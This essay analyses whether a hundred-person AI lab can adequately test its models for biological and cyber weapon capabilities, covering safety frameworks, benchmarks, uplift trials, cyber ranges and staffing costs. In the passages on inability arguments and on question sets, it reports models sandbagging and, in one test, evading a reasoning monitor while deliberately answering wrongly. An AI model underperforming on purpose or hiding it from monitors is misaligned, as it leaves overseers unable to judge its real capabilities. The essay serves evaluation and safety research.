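# Whether a laboratory of one hundred people can adequately evaluate its own models for dangerous capabilities

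## What dangerous capability evaluation is and what would count as adequate

A dangerous capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, whether or not it normally would. Developers of advanced models run these tests before release, mostly in three areas: help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability to do AI research or other long technical work unsupervised. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around refusals, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing. Evaluators therefore try to measure what a model can do separately from whether it refuses.

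Developers use evaluation results to make release decisions under a safety framework, a published policy on what they test for and which safeguards follow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A model that crosses this threshold needs tighter security against theft and filters that block dangerous exchanges. OpenAI's framework has two levels. The company will not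 deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

If an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the laboratory releases the model with weak protection. A false alarm delays the product or leads the laboratory to add filters it did not need.

### One round, from threat model to decision

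The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes in detail how companies run these tests. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, so its account reflects companies with plenty of specialists. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) summarizes the process in four steps: work out how a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for that harm, try to get the model to do them, and act if it can.

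An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and at which steps an AI model would help. Evaluators write it with experts in the field. For a biological attack by amateurs, those experts may conclude that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops most people, and the evaluators then test how much the model helps with that skill.

Nobody can test a model by having it build a weapon, so evaluators must next choose stand-in tests. The Forum describes three kinds, from least to most expensive. A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests for the particular ability that experts think holds attackers back, often against a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task. For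 a model near a threshold, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look worrying. A threat simulation plays out a large part of the attack from end to end. In biology, that can mean an uplift study, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. Simulations come closest to testing the real threat, but the Forum warns that they may cost too much to repeat for every model.

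Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators rewrite prompts, allow repeated attempts and build a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step as an agent. Some developers keep a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusal and ignorance can look the same in the score. They may also train that version further on the dangerous subject. How far evaluators should go depends on the attacker in the threat model. A lone amateur will try well-known tricks, while a funded group may retrain the model.

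Running the tasks is the most mechanical part of an evaluation. The model attempts each task several times in an isolated computing environment, with a token budget that limits how much text it can read and write per attempt. Software can score tasks with checkable answers, such as a hacking exercise in which the model must retrieve a hidden string, while specialists grade open-ended tasks. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a broken tool or a badly worded instruction can make the model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

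To interpret a score as evidence of risk, evaluators must decide what level of performance would really lower the barrier to an attack, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as among the hardest parts of the job. Under one rule, the barrier remains if novices with the model's help still do much worse than a trained expert on the key tasks. This rule assumes that people well below expert level pose little danger, and a domain expert must judge whether that assumption is sound in each case.

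The last steps are review and the release decision. Most frontier developers keep the testers separate from the team that built the model, and some appoint additional reviewers to challenge the method. Someone with the authority to stop the release and formal responsibility for any remaining risk then decides whether to go ahead. The public learns about this process mainly through the model card, which reports the model's tests and limits.

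### What carries over to the next model

A laboratory can reuse its threat models, task sets, grading guides, human baselines and sealed test environment, but it has to repeat elicitation, runs, transcript reading, interpretation and review for each model. A 2024 guide from METR roughly estimates the effort for elicitation as what a small team could hopefully manage within a month, "once they're set up and experienced". That estimate leaves out setup and gaining experience, which are most of the work for a newcomer. The guide also dates from a time when models worked as agents for minutes or hours, and longer tasks take more time to run and produce transcripts that take more time to read.

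Even the reusable part of an evaluation, the task set, has to be replaced as models improve. METR (2025) reported in November that the tasks behind its main measure of autonomy mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, that leading models could already complete many of them, and that it was building longer ones. Anthropic (2026) described the same problem in biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily.

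Old models need fresh tests too, because prompting methods and tools keep improving after release. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers behind the leaders, suggests a full round for the first model that passes its cheap early thresholds. After that it asks for another at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the effective compute of the last one tested. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods.)

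The one-off costs are no lower for a smaller company. A laboratory that releases one model a year needs the same virology questions and human baseline as one that releases ten, but spreads their cost over a tenth as many releases.

### Five checks of adequacy

An evaluation is adequate for a release decision if it passes five checks: coverage, elicitation, exclusion, timing and independence.

Coverage means that the tests address the threats relevant to the model. It fails when evaluators overlook a route to harm or test the wrong step on a route they know. The Forum gives the example of a model that is judged harmless because it does badly at thinking up new biological threats, although it could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

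Elicitation is adequate when it matches what a serious attacker would do. If the company hosts the model, an attacker can keep trying different prompts and give the model tools. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model, so an attacker can also fine-tune it, and the company can never recall the release. Testing only the finished model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, falls short in both cases, and by much more when the weights are open.

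Exclusion means that the result can rule a capability out as well as detect it. A test can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones if it is so easy that harmless models pass or so hard that dangerous ones fail. Anthropic calls its own position in biology a "zone of ambiguity" because passing the quick tests removes the strong argument that risk is low but doesn't provide a strong argument that it is high.

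An evaluation is timely if its results arrive before the decision they are meant to inform. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle its question about biological risk, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. A company that hosts its model can sometimes start with a limited release and keep testing, but one that releases open weights needs its results before the release.

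Independence requires that someone without a stake in the release can check the work, with enough access and records to dispute its conclusions. Separate teams provide some independence in a company of thousands, but less in a company of a hundred, where the value of most employees' shares depends on the same launch. Under METR's template, a committee and an outside organisation make the final determination together. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also appoints board members, can request external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

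### Whether a test can show that a capability is absent

Of the five, exclusion is the one that critics think no laboratory can meet. A developer that releases a model after tests find no dangerous capabilities relies on what *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls an inability argument, which tries to show that the model could not perform the dangerous action "even if it was sufficiently motivated to do so". But a model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester tested it badly.

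Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, it exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A safety argument based on the 5% figure would have stopped being valid within months.

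Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to deceive its overseers. The reviewers objected that the company had offered no proof that the model was not sandbagging and that part of its test suite was narrow. They added that behavioural tests alone, when nobody can see inside the model, cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise called current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

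Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts numbers on what a clean result is worth. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at a rate *p* per trial or at a lower, acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. If *n* independent trials turn up nothing, the odds on the worse hypothesis change by the factor

$$\Lambda = \left[\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right]^{n}$$

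With 520 prompts, a harm rate *p* of one in a thousand and *r* at one half, that factor is 0.77, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Halving the odds takes roughly ln 2 / (*p*(1 − *r*)) trials, which at the same *r* is 138 if the harm rate is one in a hundred and about 139,000 if it is one in a hundred thousand. An ordinary benchmark is therefore enough for common harms, but no affordable benchmark is enough for rare catastrophic ones.

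By the same formula, the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between how often a test procedure would succeed against a dangerous model and how often it would succeed against a safe one. If a skilled campaign would succeed nine times in ten against the first and one time in ten against the second, a single attempt that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the one-in-a-thousand rate. Kaur chose those rates for illustration, and a laboratory would have to justify its own. Still, the comparison fairly clearly suggests that a small company would learn more by using a good tester than by adding prompts.

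The usual reply to the critics is that evaluations cannot provide absolute proof but can support a smaller claim. Under METR's template, evaluators find a task that the dangerous capability would require, then show that the model cannot do it even after a significant effort of the kind that a malicious actor with the full weights might make. A finding might read: two experienced people with retraining access and a month could not get the model to do X, and every route to the weapon that our experts know of requires X. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind such findings, chiefly that the threat model is complete, that the stand-in task is fair and that elicitation was sufficient, and to have outside experts judge them. To allow for some of the error, a developer can set its warning threshold well below the capability level it fears and give each result an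 expiry date.

The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can justify those assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle for misuse by people, since evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. They think current evaluations fall short of that, and they note that open weights put attackers on essentially the same footing as evaluators. They see no way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, because evaluators would have to find the limit of what the model itself can do. This objection seems right against any certificate of safety, but much weaker against a dated claim about a specific attacker with a specific budget. That narrower claim is good enough to act on while the model is well below the threshold. As the model nears the threshold, cheap tests stop being informative, just when the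 answer matters most. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards at that point without waiting for certainty. A company that hosts its model can do the same, but one that publishes the weights cannot rely on filters that any user can remove.

### What a laboratory of one hundred people looks like

Reflection AI, a New York company founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, had about 60 people when it raised $2 billion in October 2025. *Ex-DeepMind stars raise $2B for a new US open-source AI giant* (Çıtak, 2025) describes the staff as mainly researchers and engineers working on infrastructure, training data and algorithms.

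Scaling that pattern up gives a rough estimate for a company of one hundred. Such a company might have 65 people building and training models, 15 working on the product and with customers, and 15 covering finance, law, hiring and security. That leaves five for safety of every kind, including training the model to refuse. At 46 working weeks a year, they supply 230 person-weeks of work, and they are unlikely to include a virologist. This split is an assumption, and a determined founder could change it.

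A well-funded small laboratory can acquire compute more easily than expertise. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month for chips from July 2026 through 2029. Forlini's *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026) puts that deal at $6.3 billion and reports a further $1 billion agreement with a cloud provider. For a company of exactly one hundred, the larger contract alone would come to $1.5 million per employee per month. A laboratory can buy computing power with a single contract, and a few dozen engineers can keep a very large cluster in use, but it has to find and persuade specialists in pathogens or in exploiting software one at a time. A small laboratory may therefore have ample compute for test runs but nobody who can interpret the results.

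That much compute also doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier. Forlini reports that Beam, Reflection's first model, scored about the same as a Chinese open model that already had a successor. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, adds that Beam trailed the top Chinese models on a widely used test of agents. A lab behind the frontier needs to do much less evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum says that models expected to stay well below the frontier typically skip the full assessment because early screening provides enough evidence. Such a lab can also argue from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that posed by existing models and tools, which may be small if an equally capable model is already free to download.

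Matching a rival's model is not evidence of safety if nobody tested the rival's model properly, and two models with equal general scores can differ in their biology capabilities. The Forum accepts a comparison with a model that is safe only because of its safeguards if the new model will have similar ones, but a developer that releases open weights can rarely promise that.

A laboratory can trail today's leaders by a wide margin and still be far past the frontier of early 2024, which METR's template gives as an example of where to draw its line. Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025. In late 2026, a company eighteen months behind Anthropic would be releasing models about as capable as the ones that prompted that step. It would need bottleneck tests and experts to interpret the results, much as Anthropic did, with perhaps five people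 to do the work.

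## What biological evaluations require

Those five people are least likely to have the right skills in biology. The tests range from quizzes that software marks in an afternoon to trials in which untrained people spend weeks doing laboratory work. Tests that more closely resemble what an attacker would have to do take more specialist time.

### Questions that software can mark

The easiest tests to run are multiple-choice sets on dangerous knowledge. At a rough estimate, one engineer could run several on a new model within a week without consulting a biologist. That is good enough to screen a model that its developer expects to fall well short of a threshold. But a model may answer a question wrongly even when it knows the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on WMDP, one such set, fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when researchers told it to do badly.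 When they also told it to escape detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers.

Troubleshooting tests come closer to bench work, because the model has to explain why an experiment went wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists with doctorates, or close to finishing them, wrote and peer-reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A random guess has a one in 16 chance of being right on a question with four statements, and a one in 1,024 chance on a question with ten. The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%, and an expert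 at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%.

The leading models now score about twice as high. In September 2026, OpenAI measured 55.8% for Astra and Anthropic measured 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average as notable, and OpenAI uses 31% as its warning line. A score below those lines would still be reassuring if the testers had tried hard to draw out the model's ability. From a score above them, a developer learns only that it needs better tests. Companies also run the test differently. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text questions and gives the full size of the set as 279, so its score may not be comparable with OpenAI's.

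OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench illustrates the work involved in writing such a test. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves that are not available online. They devised three faults for each, other experts reviewed the resulting 156 questions, and 12 more took the test to provide a human baseline. Suppose each procedure took a day and a half to write and review, and each of the 12 spent two and a half days on the test. That comes to 108 working days, or about 22 person-weeks of specialist time, excluding project management. OpenAI is already considering retiring the test because Astra scores 48.4%, compared with 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile.

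How a laboratory scores refusals can decide whether a model passes. On 60 unpublished questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with refusals counted as right. The expert baseline was 80%. A laboratory can narrow that gap by testing a version of its model that rarely refuses, but Anthropic found that its own version still refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks. Somebody has to read the answers to determine whether the model refused or underperformed.

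### Red-teaming and planning tasks

In expert red-teaming, specialists work directly with a model to probe its weaknesses. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers. Each developed a catastrophic scenario with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered insights few people could provide. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

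Experts on a small panel can disagree widely. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September, two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. One of the April experts also warned that a model may seem most helpful on the subjects a user knows least, because the user can't see its mistakes there. Assuming twelve experts each give three days, a panel takes only about seven person-weeks, but few people are qualified to serve on one.

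A planning task also requires a comparison group. Also in April, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete laboratory procedure for a known virus in 16 hours. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders used a 96-point marking scheme that included 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The Mythos Preview group made an average of 4.3 critical errors and the Opus 4.6 group made 6.6. Anthropic's threshold for concern, set beforehand, was fewer than 1.8, and nobody produced a complete procedure. At 16 hours each, the 28 participants' work came to about 11 person-weeks, and qualified people then had to mark the results.

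Trials of this size can also give conflicting results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise by Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, in which six teams planned the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with the 16 hours the teams had. When the firm repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With two or three teams on each side, a single strong team can decide the result. I trust either ranking less than the finding that AI narrows the gap between generalists and specialists.

 

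According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven large developers to have reported a controlled trial with human participants by July 2025. Anthropic hired groups of eight to ten people through two contractors and paid Deloitte, a consultancy, to grade their plans.

### The laboratory trial

Unlike these tests, an uplift study in a laboratory measures whether a model helps people do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

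The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks from late June 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three model the core of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the team kept the tasks biologically unconnected and used no dangerous pathogens. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

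On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, the models made no detectable difference. Four people in the model group succeeded (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In a pooled analysis designed after the results were known, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

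The trial was too small for the success rates it met. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The *z* terms are 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and 1.282 for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The expected rates give 72 people per group, close to the 75 that the team planned for. But with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the same formula, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's actual 6.6% would take about 440 people per group. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect on the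 complete workflow.

Such a trial is slow for reasons that money can't easily fix. Cells take time to grow, novices need weeks to learn, and staff have to pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and analyse the results. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about three-quarters of the way through the trial, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. The results came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview two months later. A larger or longer trial would have more statistical power, but its results would lag further behind new models.

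The team had chosen models that did well on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but the trial showed that novices gained little from them on the hardest tasks. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to know what to ask and recognize a bad answer. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the DNA task the models often got the sequences and supplies wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. The team warns against treating the results as a worst case, since better-trained users or better tools could get more out of the same models.

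The delay helps a laboratory behind the frontier. If the laboratory trails by about eighteen months, its new models roughly match those in the trial in general ability, and it can cite the results instead of running its own study. Because the trial's models had no safety filters, the results are also relevant to open-weight models. The laboratory would still have to show that its model is no better at biology than the mid-2025 models, and that retraining or newer tools would not make it better. It could use the cheaper tests for this, but would need someone who understands them to run them.

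### Who did the work for the large developers

Large developers buy much of their biological testing. The table lists the main biological tests reported for two models released in September 2026.

| Model | Test | Outside contribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio supplied the questions and also tested the model itself |
| | Open-ended questions on published procedures | FutureHouse supplied the original questions; 19 scientists set the baseline |
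| | Unpublished questions on hands-on knowledge | Gryphon Scientific helped write them |
| | TroubleshootingBench | Scientists with doctorates wrote the questions; 12 independent experts set the baseline |
| | Four tests of biological prediction | Dyno Therapeutics, Velocity Bio and academic researchers supplied data or tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Red-teaming | External experts worked alongside internal ones |
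| | Crop-defence planning exercise | Frontier Design Group ran it; independent experts graded it |
| | Two long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop them |
| | Virology Capabilities Test and a DNA-screening test | SecureBio supplied both |
| | Two tests of sequence design and prediction | Dyno Therapeutics supplied them, with 57 human results for one |

Governments also contribute. In February 2026, Anthropic reported red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The companies' own staff mostly prepared the models, ran the automated tests and interpreted the results.

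Even with all this help, neither company settled whether its model had crossed the lower threshold, which concerns help for people with limited training. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning lines on three of four tests, and OpenAI applied its safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic also applied safeguards to Mythos 5.1 as a precaution, saying that it is difficult to be fully confident either way. Once strong safeguards are in place, Anthropic may spend less time on the question, and it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. A hundred-person laboratory that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on such safeguards, so it may need better evidence about the lower threshold than Anthropic does, and it has far fewer people to gather it.

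### What a laboratory cannot improvise

The scarcest input is biosecurity judgement, the ability to tell which steps hold an attacker back and whether a model makes them easier. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set warning thresholds for its newest tests and still describes the choice as difficult. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA-screening test because its automatic marking may accept designs that would not work and reject some that would. An engineer looking only at the score would probably miss that problem. The work also needs software expertise, because a biologist might miss a fault like the one OpenAI found in transcripts of another test, where a variable's name had revealed to some versions of the model how many correct answers to expect.

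Good test questions are hard to obtain because they stop being reliable once published. Developers may train on them by accident, and some would also help an attacker. Dyno's sequences and the Gryphon questions remain unpublished to keep them out of training data. A small laboratory therefore has to negotiate access and show that it can store the material safely, which may take longer than running the test.

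Testing also produces sensitive material. After a red-teaming round, the laboratory has both a model that rarely refuses requests and transcripts of experts using it to develop catastrophic scenarios, many of which the experts consider largely feasible. Only a few named people should be able to open the transcripts, even if the company plans to publish its weights, because they contain the experts' knowledge as well as the model's.

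Physical experiments need a suitable laboratory, trained staff, a biosafety committee and, if they involve human subjects, an ethics board. OpenAI also used an outside company for this work. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes OpenAI's collaboration with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, in which human scientists carried out the model's suggestions and gave it the results.

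### What to hold, and what to buy or share

The following estimate is for a laboratory whose model may be near the lower threshold. It assumes one full round of testing, a red team of 12 experts working three days each, and a planning task with 20 participants working 16 hours each. Two graders each spend half a day on every plan. The in-house figures are judgements about a competent team doing this for the first time.

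| Work | In-house person-weeks | Bought or shared person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, choice of tests and warning lines (once) | 8 | Occasional advice |
| Low-refusal model, secure storage and test software (once) | 12 | None |
| Contracts and access to restricted questions (once) | 4 | About 22 to write one new set |
| Automated tests, elicitation and transcript reading (per model) | 9 | None |
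| Expert red-teaming (per model) | 2 | 7 |
| Planning task (per model) | 2 | 12 |
| Interpretation and written findings (per model) | 3 | Outside review |
| Laboratory uplift trial | Reading published results | About 230 for staff and 570 for participants |

Without a new question set or a laboratory trial, the first round takes about 40 person-weeks in-house and 19 bought from outside. Later rounds take about 16 in-house if the tests are still hard enough. The laboratory needs at least a biosecurity specialist, preferably full-time, and an engineer for roughly half the year. The specialist must help choose the tests, not just consult at the end, because that choice determines what the results can show. If the laboratory has only one specialist, nobody else there can check that person's judgement, so it should also pay for an outside review.

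In the uplift trial reported by Hong and colleagues, participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would be around $570,000, far less than a company like Reflection spends on chips. The main obstacle is staff time. If the ten authors at Active Site, which ran the trial, each spent half a year on it, they used as many person-weeks as the five safety employees of a hundred-person company can supply in a year. They also had help from a ten-member advisory board, three adjudicators and staff from six large AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic funders paid for the work, and a small laboratory could join a shared study on similar terms.

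## What cyber evaluations require

Hacking tests need no wet laboratory or volunteers, and software can usually check whether an attack worked. A hundred-person AI company also employs plenty of engineers who could learn to run them. But the tests become too easy within months, and a model good enough to pass the hard ones may attack somebody outside the test.

### Self-contained challenges

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF. An evaluator hides a short string of text, the flag, in a computer system with a security flaw, and the model has to exploit that flaw to retrieve the string. Software can grade thousands of attempts because it only has to check whether each answer matches the flag.

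OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a typical setup. The company collected public challenges in areas such as breaking into web applications, taking programs apart to find flaws, and cryptography. Its in-house security expert sorted them by difficulty into school, university and professional levels. The model had a Linux machine with common hacking tools and attempted each challenge 16 times. OpenAI now reports only the professional level, because the other two have become too easy for its models.

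Scores from different testers may not be comparable. OpenAI measures how often at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model solves a challenge with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{k}$$

OpenAI counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds one time in ten would score 72%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports the average success rate, so the same model would score 10%. OpenAI's measure is better for assessing the risk from an attacker who can retry easily, and AISI's is better for one who may get only one chance.

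To compare models with people, AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task. It timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). From these figures it calculates a time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed at a given rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

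Models can now solve nearly all of this set too. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. By May, it solved all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the testers lifted the cap on how much text it could use. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so the set has little room left to measure more capable models.

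Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. If a laboratory wrote ten new 12-hour challenges and timed three experts on each, the timing alone would take 360 hours, or nine person-weeks of specialist work.

### Tests on real vulnerabilities

Testing a model on real software resembles an attack more closely than a CTF challenge does, because nobody planted the flaws or planned a solution. CVE-Bench, a public test, contains 40 known flaws in open-source web applications. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 a general goal for each task, with no description of the flaw and no source code, so the model had to probe the application from outside. OpenAI averaged the results of three attempts, because an attacker who wants to hit many targets unnoticed needs to succeed consistently. The comparison with human skill is weak, since it rests on the judgment of OpenAI's security experts that these flaws are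 relatively straightforward. Despite its size, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its own systems.

Known vulnerabilities soon stop being a fair test of a model. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the Italian company noze on OpenAI's September 2026 model, reports that Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra's training data may have included some of the older vulnerabilities, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the original test could no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model.

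The most demanding tests require a model to find flaws that nobody has reported. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, runs such tests in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are only a rough guide to what a model will find difficult.

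Testing a model on unreported flaws requires someone to supply them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a client's request for a harder version of a popular benchmark, using serious vulnerabilities that nobody had published. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying them on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. One leading AI company dismissed the concern, telling Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities by itself on the open internet.

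At those prices, a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Reflection AI's main chip contract costs more than that in half a day, so a well-funded small laboratory could afford it. Owning the set would be harder, because the laboratory would have to guard 20 working methods of breaking into other people's systems. People using the affected software would remain exposed for as long as the laboratory kept the flaws secret. Once it told the manufacturers, the flaws would soon become public and lose much of their value as a test. A company with five safety staff should probably leave this to specialists.

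### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, moving from machine to machine towards a goal. AISI's first large range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, though it has not measured this. It counts the steps a model completes as well as full solutions, so it can see progress before any model reaches the end.

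The table lists the institute's main range results from 2026. The institute tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April and reported results for a newer version of the model in May. In December, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). Safeguards were off in the Zero Energy tests.

| Range | Model | Full solutions | Token limit or median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
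| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (average 16 steps) | 100 million tokens |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) | 100 million tokens |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
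| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 per solution |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 per solution |

The first two ranges have no active defenders, and setting off alarms does not count against a model. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. Evaluators also need to check why a model failed. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

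Zero Energy is much closer to a well-run company network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median was 15.4 hours. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

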